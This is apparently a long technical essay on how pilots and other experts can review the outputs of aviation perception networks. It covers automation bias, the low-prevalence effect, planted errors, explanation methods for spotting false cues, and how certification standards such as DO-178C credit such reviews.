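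Other recent studies found less bias. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers. It stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers, though that figure comes from only 30 readings. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. They abandoned a correct first judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and corrected a wrong one after correct advice in 29 others. The rate among assessments with wrong advice must be higher than 7%, because the 560 include those in which the advice was right.

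The task and the participants may explain some of the variation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four had experts doing their usual kind of work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. Pilots reading airport signs may therefore be somewhat less prone to the bias, though reviewing thousands of images is not part of their usual work.

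AI help can also improve experts' results overall. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that 12 radiologists who read 150 mammograms in a 2025 study performed better with AI. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. At those rates, AI help would raise overall accuracy if the AI was right more than about 26% of the time.

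But a hospital wants the most accurate answer the reviewer and network can give together, while an end-of-training review is supposed to find the network's errors. Agreeing with the network more often when it is right doesn't help find those errors, so the 4.8-point loss is the relevant result.

### When errors are rare

In the best-known experiment on rare targets, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had observers search for targets in an artificial airport baggage-screening task. Observers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

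Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether experts do the same at work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 hospital radiologists. This raised the share of mammograms showing cancer from 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing that they were in a study, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one found each of the other eight. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, but radiologists would presumably try harder with apparently real patients than in a test.

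Signal detection theory separates two possible causes of such misses. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well an observer can distinguish targets from everything else. (Doctors use the same word for the share of cases detected.) The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the observer wants before reporting a target. They follow from the share of targets reported, H, and the share of non-targets wrongly reported, F:

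d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. In the laboratory, the radiologists had H = 0.88 and F = 0.27, which gives d′ = 1.79 and c = −0.28. In the clinic, they had H = 0.70 and F = 0.20, which gives d′ = 1.37 and c = 0.16. The radiologists apparently demanded more evidence when cancer was rare, and may also have become worse at distinguishing it. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe the shift in criterion as the main cause of the effect across the research literature, and report earlier findings that it affects professionals much as it does novices.

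A company can correct for a strict criterion by asking pilots for the probability that an output is wrong, instead of a yes or no, and sending every output above 10% to adjudication. But this can't recover errors that the pilots never noticed.

People searching for several kinds of item also tend to miss the rarest kinds. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who keeps finding harmless mix-ups between direction signs and taxiway names may therefore still miss the one misread holding-position sign.

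The prevalence effect also distorts comparisons between versions of a network. Suppose one version makes 100 errors and its successor makes ten, and the reviewers' miss rate rises from 12% to 30%, as it did for the radiologists. The reviewers find 88 errors in the first version and seven in the second. Errors fell by a factor of ten, but the errors found fell by a factor of more than twelve, so the review overstates the improvement.

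### What changes when nobody is in a hurry

Pilots reviewing stored outputs don't have an aircraft to fly, but the lack of time pressure may help less than one would expect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that classic vigilance experiments used signals that soon disappeared, while in screening work the image stays on view until the expert moves on. Radiologists still missed rare cancers under those conditions. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, summarise attempts to slow people down. A forced delay or a chance to correct the last answer removes errors caused by pressing a key too soon in easy searches, but neither solves the problem in difficult ones. In the pathology experiment, time pressure made the errors larger but not more frequent.

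A second look helps if misses are random lapses. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, describe a simple search for a letter T among Ls in which people miss 5% to 10% of targets. In that task, missing a target once hardly changes the chance of missing it again. But *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports that, in displays with two kinds of target, people missed the same target twice in 12.8% of cases, when chance predicted 6.8%. A pilot who overlooked a clear sign because of a wandering mind will probably see it the next day, but may miss a sign half buried in snow both times.

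Monotony makes lapses more likely. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. They concluded, in the words of their title, that "low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering." In aviation, the Flight Safety Foundation (1989) similarly warned that very reliable automation turns the pilot into a monitor waiting for improbable deviations, and that fatigue makes this worse.

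Reviewing most sign images also differs from searching a mammogram. Where the network has drawn a box, the pilot knows where to look and only has to classify the sign. Caruso and colleagues describe classification experiments in which people who received no feedback broadened a category as its members became rarer. A pilot who has seen no serious error for two hours might start marking slightly loose boxes as errors. Written limits on what counts as an error should prevent most of this broadening.

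### Recording the pilot's answer first

Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* advises radiologists to read each image before opening the AI's answer, and calls this the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. But an experiment led by Pesapane suggests that reading the image first gives little protection by itself. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI ratings, after the team had shifted 30% of the ratings by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the radiologists followed the wrong rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first. When they saw it after their own reading, they changed a correct answer to match it in 33.9% of cases.

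A company can avoid this by not letting pilots change their first answers. If a pilot has second thoughts after seeing the network's output, the company can record those separately. A radiologist has to give the patient one final judgement, but a reviewing pilot never has to choose between the two answers.

A blind review should also weaken the prevalence effect. The pilot names the sign in every image instead of looking for the network's rare errors, so the task feels the same whether the network is right 90% or 99.9% of the time. Rare signs remain a problem, as do images in which the sign is hard to find. Nobody appears to have tested this reasoning on reviewers of a perception network.

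A pilot who names every sign without seeing the network's answer needs more time than one who only approves or rejects that answer, and will make slips that the network's output would have prevented. If the pilot is wrong on 1% of 10,000 images and the network on 0.1%, their answers will differ on about 110 images, and the network will be wrong on only about ten of those. Another pilot then has to settle the mismatches, preferably without knowing which answer came from the network.

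Some judgements can't be made blind, because a pilot has to see the output to decide whether a box is accurate enough or how dangerous an error would be. For these, the company can at least make disagreeing as easy as agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations and corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A review tool therefore encourages approval if approving a box takes one click and rejecting it requires a new box and a written comment. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning made non-experts less likely to adopt an AI's bias. A warning is easy to add, but it is unclear how long its effect would last in a review that takes several days.

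### Planting known errors

A company can measure how many errors its pilots miss by planting outputs it knows are wrong. Airports already do something similar. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of guns and explosives into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners learn at once when they have found a fake, and those who score too low in a month must take extra training.

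Suppose the company plants 50 wrong outputs among the 10,000, and its pilots catch 40. The estimated catch rate is 40 ÷ 50 = 80%, with an exact binomial 95% interval of 66% to 90% if every planted error had the same independent chance of being caught. If the pilots also find 20 real errors, the estimated total is 20 ÷ 0.80 = 25, so they have probably missed about five. The uncertainty in the catch rate alone gives a range of 22 to 30 for this total. If the pilots had found no real errors, a catch rate of 66% would raise the upper limit on the error rate from 0.03% to about 0.045%.

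More planted errors give a more precise estimate. If the pilots caught 160 out of 200, the interval would narrow to roughly 74% to 85%, and the extra images would take less than half an hour to review. But planting errors also makes wrong outputs more common. If the network makes ten real errors in 10,000 outputs, adding 200 fakes raises the share of wrong outputs from 0.1% to about 2%. This may make the pilots more alert, in which case the measured catch rate would not apply to a review without fakes. That isn't a problem if the company plants errors throughout the review, but the company can't apply the result to an earlier review that had none.

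A more serious problem is that planted errors may be easier to see than real ones. The simplest way to create one is to take a clear image and replace the correct answer with a wrong one. A pilot will notice at once that a plainly visible red sign does not say "direction". Real errors tend to occur where snow, glare or distance has confused the network, and the same conditions make it harder for the pilot to see what is wrong. The 40 catches could conceal a pattern like this:

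| Kind of planted error | Planted | Caught | Catch rate and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class on a clearly visible sign | 30 | 30 | 100% (88% to 100%) |
| Wrong class on a sign partly hidden by snow or glare | 20 | 10 | 50% (27% to 73%) |

If nine out of ten real errors involve partly hidden signs, reviewers catch 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 50% = 55% of real errors, well below the overall figure of 80%.

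The company could plant real mistakes made by earlier versions of the network, which would resemble the current version's errors more closely. Even these would be a biased selection, because somebody had to discover them first, so they would exclude any kind of error that has escaped every check so far. Evans and colleagues faced the same limitation, because they could plant only cancers that a screening had eventually detected, including some that an earlier screening had overlooked.

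Practice on one kind of planted error can widen the gap between how often reviewers catch that kind and how often they catch others. Becker and colleagues had people search for a T or an O, both rare, among similar letters, and added displays with a known target and feedback. When the added targets were all the same letter, people found more of the real targets of that letter but no more of the other. If a company plants only misread signs, its pilots may get better at spotting those while missing as many undetected signs as before.

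Planted errors should therefore include empty outputs, in which the network has supposedly found no sign. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and tested AI reviewers on them. The seven that no system caught were all omissions. Human experts may not share this weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught omissions about as often as factual errors. But they caught only a quarter to a third of each, so a company should not assume a catch rate of 80% without measuring it.

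### Enriched samples and feedback

A company can raise the share of errors its pilots see by giving them mostly doubtful outputs, but how much depends on how well it can select those outputs. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Wolfe's calculation that if AI safely removed half of all screening mammograms, the share with cancer would rise only from 0.4% to 0.8%. The DEM monitor could do better, with perhaps one error in every 29 flagged outputs instead of one in 100. To get close to 50%, the company needs reference labels, so that it can mix outputs that disagree with the labels and a similar number that agree. The pilots will then probably object to more correct outputs. In the random sample of unflagged outputs, errors are as rare as before.

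Feedback can help or hurt the detection of rare targets. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Lyu and colleagues on recognising blasts, a kind of abnormal blood cell. When blasts were rare and people were told after each image whether they had been right, both novices and experts became more reluctant to report one. Without feedback, their willingness to report blasts did not change significantly. Presumably, people learn how rare the target is from a long series of confirmed "no" answers.

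*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for blasts without feedback during the main task, but knew in advance how common blasts were. When only 10% of the cells were blasts, the students missed 51.1% of them. Telling pilots before a review that the network scored 99.9% may therefore be unwise, because it would let them know that errors are rare.

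Epping and colleagues then tried a remedy on a commercial labelling platform. A fifth of the unlabelled images showed blasts, and the workers also received images with known answers and feedback. When half of these showed blasts, the workers missed fewer blasts in the unlabelled images than when only a fifth did. Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers also reduced misses. The team then corrected the probabilities with the formula

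ln(q ÷ (1 − q)) = γ × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) + δ,

where p is the stated probability, q is the corrected one, and γ and δ come from the images with known answers. With γ = 1 and δ = 1.4, for example, a stated probability of 20% becomes about 50%. A company could give its pilots a similar balanced set of correct and wrong outputs, with feedback on those alone. It should expect more false alarms in return. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of common targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms.

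### Second readers and shorter sessions

Adding reviewers helps only if the company combines their answers sensibly. If three pilots each catch 48.9% of errors, as the students did with rare blasts, and their misses are independent, a majority vote catches 48.4%, slightly fewer than one pilot alone. If a single objection sends an output to adjudication, the three together flag 87% of errors, but this rule produces more false alarms. Three pilots who each object to 1% of the correct outputs would send about 300 of the 10,000 to adjudication.

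In practice, reviewers often miss the same errors. Chen and Howe cite earlier work in which, if one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. The company can check for this with its planted errors. Two pilots who each miss ten of the 50 should have about two misses in common if their misses are independent. If they have six in common, the second pilot adds much less than the calculation assumes.

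Chen and Howe also tested whether planted targets could replace a second reader. Having only one person view each test image left time to add enough planted targets that 44% of all images contained one, instead of 4%. People found more real targets than with double reading but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not convincingly improve. The experiments were small and used students looking at artificial images, but Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial.

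Shorter sessions should reduce fatigue, but nobody has established the right length for reviewing runway signs. The radiologists in the laboratory session missed only 12% of cancers in about three hours, though half of their cases were positive. At ten seconds an image, one pilot would need 56 half-hour sessions to review 10,000 outputs. The company could spread the planted errors evenly and compare the catch rates in the first and second halves of the sessions. With only 50 planted errors, it would notice a large drop, such as from 23 out of 25 to 15 out of 25, but could easily overlook a smaller one.

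## Can explanations show an expert that a network is right for the wrong reason?

A pilot who catches every wrong output can still approve a network that will fail in service. Suppose that at all three airports in the test set, the holding-position signs stand on gravel and the other signs stand on grass. A network could score well by recognising gravel, and the pilot would have no reason to object because the outputs would be correct. The errors would start at the first airport where the holding-position signs stand on grass. Gravel is a false cue because it goes with the right answer in the available images but has no lasting connection with it.

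A held-out test set doesn't reveal a false cue that it shares with the training images. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give an example with text. They trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was right on 94.0% of the held-out messages, but on only 57.3% of pages from websites about the same two subjects, where guessing would give 50%. One of the words it relied on was "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. When the team removed many such words and retrained the classifier, its held-out score fell to 88.6%, but its score on the websites rose to 69.0%. Anyone choosing between the two classifiers by held-out score would have picked the one that did worse on the websites.

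Explanation methods estimate which parts of an input produced the output, so in principle they could show a pilot the gravel.

### How to compute a heat map

A heat map colours an image according to how much each part contributed to the network's output. One family of methods uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. The pixels with the largest values get the brightest colours. The resulting map is often speckled, so the SmoothGrad method averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image. A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it doesn't show how the network's output would change if a whole sign disappeared.

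The method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), makes larger changes and needs no access to the network's weights. It divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, then makes many copies with randomly chosen patches greyed out. The network scores every copy. LIME then fits a much simpler model, called a local surrogate, that predicts the score from which patches are visible. It looks for the surrogate g that minimises

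Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where f(z) is the network's score for an altered copy z, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which patches are visible in it. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) makes copies count for less the more they differ from the original, with D as the difference and σ as a setting that controls how fast the weight falls. The surrogate is a weighted sum of a few patches, and the ones with the largest weights make up the explanation.

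Suppose the image has three patches: the sign, the gravel and the sky. The network's score for "holding position" is 0.90 with everything visible, 0.80 without the sign, 0.30 without the gravel and 0.20 without either. Hiding the sky makes no difference. The surrogate

g = 0.20 + 0.10 × sign + 0.60 × gravel

fits all these scores exactly. The gravel has six times the weight of the sign, and a pilot who sees it light up should be suspicious.

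Real networks rarely behave so simply. Suppose a second network gives a score of 1 only when both the sign and the gravel are visible, and a third gives a score of 1 when either is visible. If every combination of patches counts equally, the best-fitting surrogate for each network gives the sign and the gravel a weight of 0.5 each. The two heat maps are identical, but the second network will miss a sign that stands on grass, while the third will recognize it and may report a sign wherever there is gravel.

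The brightness of a patch can also mislead. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) derives LIME's weights for a simple detector that responds when all the pixels of a certain shape are lit. LIME divides the importance evenly among the patches that contain part of the shape, so a patch with only the tip of a letter gets as much weight as one with most of the letter.

Some cues aren't confined to one part of an image, so greying out patches can't explain a model that relies on them. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". A runway detector that relied on a particular simulator's haze or colour balance would be hard to explain for the same reason.

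The reviewer has to judge whether the bright patches are the ones that should matter. Cappi and colleagues' sorted list of visual features would be a useful standard. By that list, a runway's outline and markings should light up, and the colour of the vegetation shouldn't. But if a holding-position sign lights up, the pilot reviewing it still can't tell whether the network uses the sign's lettering or only its red colour. If it uses only the colour, a red van might fool it.

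A sensible-looking map can also make a wrong answer more acceptable. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, an image network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and LIME highlighted the fretboard. They remark that the explanation increases trust in the classifier, even though its top answer is wrong, because it shows that the mistake is reasonable. An end-of-training review has to count such mistakes, so pilots should record their verdict on an output before they see its heat map, just as they should name the sign before they see the output.

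### Heat maps for runway detectors

LIME was designed for classifiers, which give one set of scores per image. A detector can return several boxes, and hiding a patch may move a box or remove it. The explanation method then needs a rule for matching a box in each altered copy to the original, and for what score to record if there is no match. Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024), in *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, observe that many explanation methods suit detectors poorly and are hard for non-specialists to interpret, and most pilots would be non-specialists.

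Chen, Zhang, Dong and Liu published BE-LIME, an adaptation for aircraft landing, in *Aerospace Systems* in 2025. Bougacha and colleagues list it among the work that builds on the LARD runway images, as a study of how to explain detectors trained on those images.

*Det-LIME* (2026) compares ordinary LIME with a version adapted for detectors, using wildlife survey images that contain many animals. One measure, the attribution ratio, reflects how much of an explanation falls on the detected animal. Ordinary LIME averaged 16% for seals and less than 4% for penguins, which were small and stood close together. The adapted version did better. Ordinary LIME would probably also struggle with a distant runway, which may be only a few pixels wide.

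Such a measure rewards explanations that highlight the object, which is a drawback for anyone looking for false cues. If a detector had learned to find penguins by the stained snow around them, a faithful explanation would highlight the snow and score badly. Developers who use this measure to choose an explanation method may pick one that hides the fault they want the pilots to see. To find out whether a method is faithful, they need to test it on a network whose false cue they already know.

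The company also has to choose which explanations to show. In 2016 LIME took about ten minutes per image on a large network, so 10,000 images would have taken 69 days. Computers are much faster now, but a pilot still has to look at every map. Ribeiro and colleagues select a small set of examples that together cover the features the model uses most. This works for text because the same word can appear in many messages. Patches from different images can't be matched in this way, and the 2016 paper leaves how to select images as an open problem.

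### Do explanations help people find a false cue?

To test this, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. They then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about their opinion of the classifier, then answered them again after seeing the same ten images with LIME explanations.

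Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 participants trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. Afterwards, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

This is a large change, but the experiment made the cue easy to find. Both mistakes suggested snow as the cue, and almost half the students had thought of it without help. The experiment had no control group that looked again without explanations. The students also didn't judge a sound classifier, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would have reduced their trust in one too. The pilots' task would be harder, because perhaps one output in a hundred would be wrong and they would have no reason to suspect the gravel.

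In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied cues that the reviewer doesn't already suspect. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, detect arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a false cue to every image of one class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They confirmed that the resulting networks depended on the cue, and compared them with sound networks that ignored it.

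The first test compared the heat maps by computer, using a visual similarity score where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays with the tag, four gradient methods produced maps that scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map highlighting only the tag. So the methods pointed to the tag when the network relied on it. But the maps for a sound network, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61. A reviewer could easily have rejected a good network because of such a map. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

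If the X-rays contained no tag, the reviewer had even less evidence of the fault. For three of the four methods, the faulty and sound networks' maps of these hand X-rays looked different, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. But a pilot who reviews a single network has no sound version to compare it with, and nothing in a map of an untagged X-ray would suggest a tag.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some received a warning about possible false cues. One group saw only the predictions, and the others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad produced heat maps. TCAV, a concept method, measured how strongly the answer depended on concepts that somebody had defined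 in advance, such as stripes. The third method showed the training images with the most influence on the prediction. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

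Only the people who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who didn't know what to look for, but the ratings suggest that heat maps may have helped slightly. Without a warning, people who saw heat maps gave the faulty network a 3 and the sound one a 4, while those without explanations gave both a 4. A rating of 3 doesn't reject a network, but it might be enough to prompt further tests in an end-of-training review. The training images were less useful, since people who saw them gave every network a 3.

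*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply published the same year, proposes another way to measure whether explanations contain information about an unknown false cue, and reports that some may. Even if they do, a person still has to notice that information among thousands of maps.

All three studies are several years old and used networks that are now small or outdated. Experts may still need to know the cue in advance, however, because that need comes from how the explanation methods work. TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has supplied, and a heat map is easiest to interpret for someone who already suspects a particular cue.

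### Inside a landing network

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* examines the quantities that a network computes between receiving an image and locating the four corners of a runway in it. The network divides the image, which is 224 by 224 pixels, into 256 square patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. A very simple final step converts these numbers into corner positions, so they must already contain almost all the information the network has about runways.

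Single numbers in such a description usually have no clear meaning. The study therefore uses an algorithm called K-SVD to find 512 recurring patterns, or atoms, so that a combination of at most eight atoms approximates the description of any patch:

z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂,

where z is the description, each d is an atom, and all but eight of the amounts x are zero. One atom might respond to the stripes at the runway's threshold and another to the texture of a particular simulator.

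The next step sorts the atoms into "content", which concerns the runway, and "style", which concerns the look of the image. The images come from four sources, two of them satellite maps, that show the same kind of scene in different ways. An atom counts as content if it is about equally common in all four sources. Suppose one atom is active in 4%, 5%, 5% and 6% of the patches from the four sources, and another in 16%, 2%, 1% and 1%. Both average 5%, but the standard deviation is 0.14 times the average for the first and 1.27 times for the second. The study ranks all atoms by this ratio and classifies the lower half as content.

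It then estimates how much each atom affects the predicted corners, based on how strongly the final step responds to the atom and how active the atom usually is. Content atoms account for about 82% of the total estimated effect. The study argues that before anyone can assure a network, the network must at least separate content from style in this way and rely mainly on content. It describes the result as the first concrete piece of the evidence about internal representations that EASA asks for in its guidance.

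The 82% is hard to interpret on its own. A second network, which had not been pretrained on general photographs, scored 80%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Yet its median error on test images was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first. Neither network had a known false cue, so the study can't show what score a faulty one would get. An atom also counts as content if it is stable across the sources, whether or not it is relevant. According to the study, if all four sources showed only clear skies, atoms that respond to clear sky would pass as content. Atoms that respond to gravel would also pass if there were gravel beside every holding-position sign.

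People therefore still have to look at the atoms. Software can display the patches in which each atom is most active, and a reviewer can judge what those patches have in common. In the study's eight slightly curated examples, the content atoms respond to threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines, and the style atoms respond to rendering artefacts and textures. Pilots could do this review without understanding the mathematics. At half a minute per atom, all 512 would take a little over four hours, much less time than reviewing 10,000 outputs. But an atom can also respond weakly to many other things, so its strongest examples may make it look more specific than it is. It would make sense to show the pilots some patches with moderate activity too.

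The study also uses the atoms to build a monitor that checks whether enough runway features are present to trust an output. The monitor needs only 34 of the 512 atoms. It scores an image with a runway higher than one cropped to remove all four runway corners 96% of the time. This shows that the atoms carry information about runways, but a cropped-out runway is an easy case. The test doesn't show that the monitor would detect a network using the wrong features when the runway is in view.

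### Changing the cue

The company can also test for a false cue directly by changing the cue and running the network again. Adebayo and colleagues used such a test to confirm which of their networks were faulty. They added the cue to images that lacked it and that the network had not assigned to the suspected class, then measured how often the answer changed to that class. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time. These limits suited an experiment with deliberately corrupted networks, but even a 9% rate would be far too high for a sign reader.

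Suppose the company takes 400 correctly classified images of direction and taxiway-name signs, replaces the grass with gravel, and finds that the network now classifies 12 of them (3%) as holding-position signs. The editing leaves unnatural edges, which could cause some of these errors. To check, the company should make the same kind of edit with a surface not suspected of misleading the network, such as concrete. If only two answers change, the gravel itself probably accounts for most of the 12. Missing a holding-position sign is more dangerous, so the company should also put holding-position signs on grass and count how many the network misses.

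Pilots are well placed to suggest what to change, because they know what usually surrounds a sign and when it doesn't. Some of their suggestions might be:

| Suspected cue | Change | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The painted holding line on the pavement | Remove the line, as snow would | The network still reports the sign |
| Anything outside the sign | Paint over the sign and leave the rest | The network reports no sign |
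| The colour red | Replace the sign with a blank red panel | The network reports no holding-position sign |
| The sign's usual place in the picture | Move it to the other side of the taxiway | The class stays the same and the box moves |

Somebody also has to decide whether a cue is false, and Adebayo and colleagues point out that this takes knowledge of the subject. A pilot might accept that a painted line makes the network more confident, since it would do the same for a human, but object if the network can't read the sign without it. The pilot doesn't need to interpret a heat map to make this judgment. Engineers can make the edits, and software can count the changed answers.

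In another example, where an airport has parallel runways, the landing network's developers mark the intended one by painting a small coloured block in a corner of the image (red for left, blue for right and green for centre). The analysis of atoms leaves this block out. A developer could test whether the network follows the block by changing it from red to blue and checking that the predicted corners move from the left runway to the right-hand one.

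The main limitation is that somebody has to think of the cue first, which also made the explanations less useful. Testing the network on images from a completely different source can reveal that it relies on a false cue nobody suspected. Bougacha and colleagues did this with detectors trained each on a single image source. The detector trained only on X-Plane did poorly, which suggests that it had adapted to the simulator's runway models and textures. Detectors trained on either of two satellite maps did fairly well on the other map, which looks similar, but less well on images with three-dimensional scenery. However, the scores alone don't identify the cue.

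Their image generator allows a more precise version of this test because it can show the view from the same aircraft position in several image sources. If a detector finds the runway in one picture and misses it in another, the cause must be how the two sources depict the scene. Engineers could show pilots such pairs side by side. The pilots might notice that the detector fails whenever the runway markings are worn or the surrounding grass is brown, and the engineers could then change only that feature and run the network again.

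## What credit do aviation certification rules give to expert review?

Suppose the company has finished its review, in which pilots named the signs before seeing the network's answers, found 80% of the planted errors and graded the real errors by their effect on a flight. The company now wants credit for the review, meaning that the regulator accepts it as evidence that a particular requirement has been met. Aviation rules give substantial credit to human review of documents, data sets and test records. But in Europe's main guidance, none of the objectives for developing and explaining a network requires pilots to judge its outputs, so the company has to fit its review under an objective written for something else.

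### Reviews in ordinary avionics software

DO-178C sets 26 objectives for level D software, 62 for level C, 69 for level B and 71 for level A. Developers verify their work by review, analysis or test. In a review, a person reads an item and judges it against a checklist or a requirement. A qualified colleague's recorded review can be enough for a written requirement to count as accurate and consistent. At the higher levels, some objectives also require independence, meaning that someone other than the author must check the item.

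DO-331, a supplement to the standard, covers software that engineers develop from a model, such as a control diagram they can run on a desktop computer. A developer who uses such a run, called a simulation, as evidence that the model is right must meet three extra objectives. The first two are that the simulation cases and procedures are correct. The third is "simulation results are correct and discrepancies explained". To meet it, a reviewer compares the recorded results with the expected ones and looks for an explanation of every mismatch.

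This is the closest the standards come to end-of-training review. A company whose network disagrees with the labels on 100 images must explain 100 discrepancies, and the pilots' findings in the earlier example (30 wrong labels, ten unreadable signs and 60 real errors) do that. Their check of randomly chosen matches supports the other half of the objective, that results recorded as correct are correct. But the objective concerns the test record, so a reviewer could probably meet it without opening any images, by confirming that the software had compared every output with its label.

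DO-178C has a matching objective for tests of the finished code. Neither objective applies at level D. From level C upwards, someone must review the results, and at level A the reviewer must be independent.

To use the simulation objective for a network, a developer has to argue that a network is a kind of model. Dmitriev and colleagues argued this in their 2021 analysis of the standards. They proposed training the network as part of the system's design and handing it to the software team in place of the low-level requirements, the detailed description from which programmers normally write code. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so nobody has to verify the network's weights at that level. Higher levels do require this verification, and Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that people can't do it by reading the network. They suggested running the network on test images instead,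 as engineers run a simulation. People then review the test cases, procedures and results.

### Who reviewed the runway-sign reader?

The work on the runway-sign reader is one of the most detailed public attempts to apply these objectives to a perception network. For the level D version, which only informs the pilot, Dmitriev and colleagues considered 11 development and verification objectives. Four of them relied on peer review. Peer reviewers read the written requirements, compared the training images with them, and confirmed that the test images, which were sorted into folders by requirement, covered every requirement. Two objectives relied on running the tests and two on writing the requirements. The study left out the other three because conventional methods would suffice. The team examined the network's detection failures only to improve the network and claimed no certification credit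 for doing so.

For the level C version, which warns the crew and can brake the aircraft, Dmitriev and colleagues added a second network and a monitor. The first network, YOLOv2, finds and classifies signs in a single pass and was trained on images from the FlightGear simulator. The second, Faster R-CNN, proposes regions that might contain a sign, then classifies them, and was trained on images from X-Plane. Different people built the two networks with different programming tools. The monitor passes on the first network's output only if the second assigns the same class and the intersection over union of their boxes is at least 0.32. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid.

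That limit is generous. Two boxes of 100 by 50 pixels can be 51 pixels apart sideways, about half their width, and still pass. The team based the limit on how closely the networks usually agreed, so that the system would be available more than 95% of the time. Whether the limit is acceptable in operation is a separate judgement, and the study doesn't describe any pilot making it. A pilot might well accept it for a system that only has to detect that a holding-position sign is ahead.

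With two networks and a monitor in place, the study treats each network as level D while claiming level C for the whole system. It then analyses 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. By its own count, the team met 14 directly, covered four by testing the model instead of the final code, and justified five by the architecture. Sorting the objectives by the evidence behind them shows what the reviewers contributed:

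| Evidence | Objectives |
|---|---|
| The trained networks themselves, which serve as the design | 1 |
| Tests of the networks | 5 |
| Peer review of the written requirements | 3 |
| Peer review of the network models against design standards | 2 |
| Check that the test images cover the requirements | 1 |
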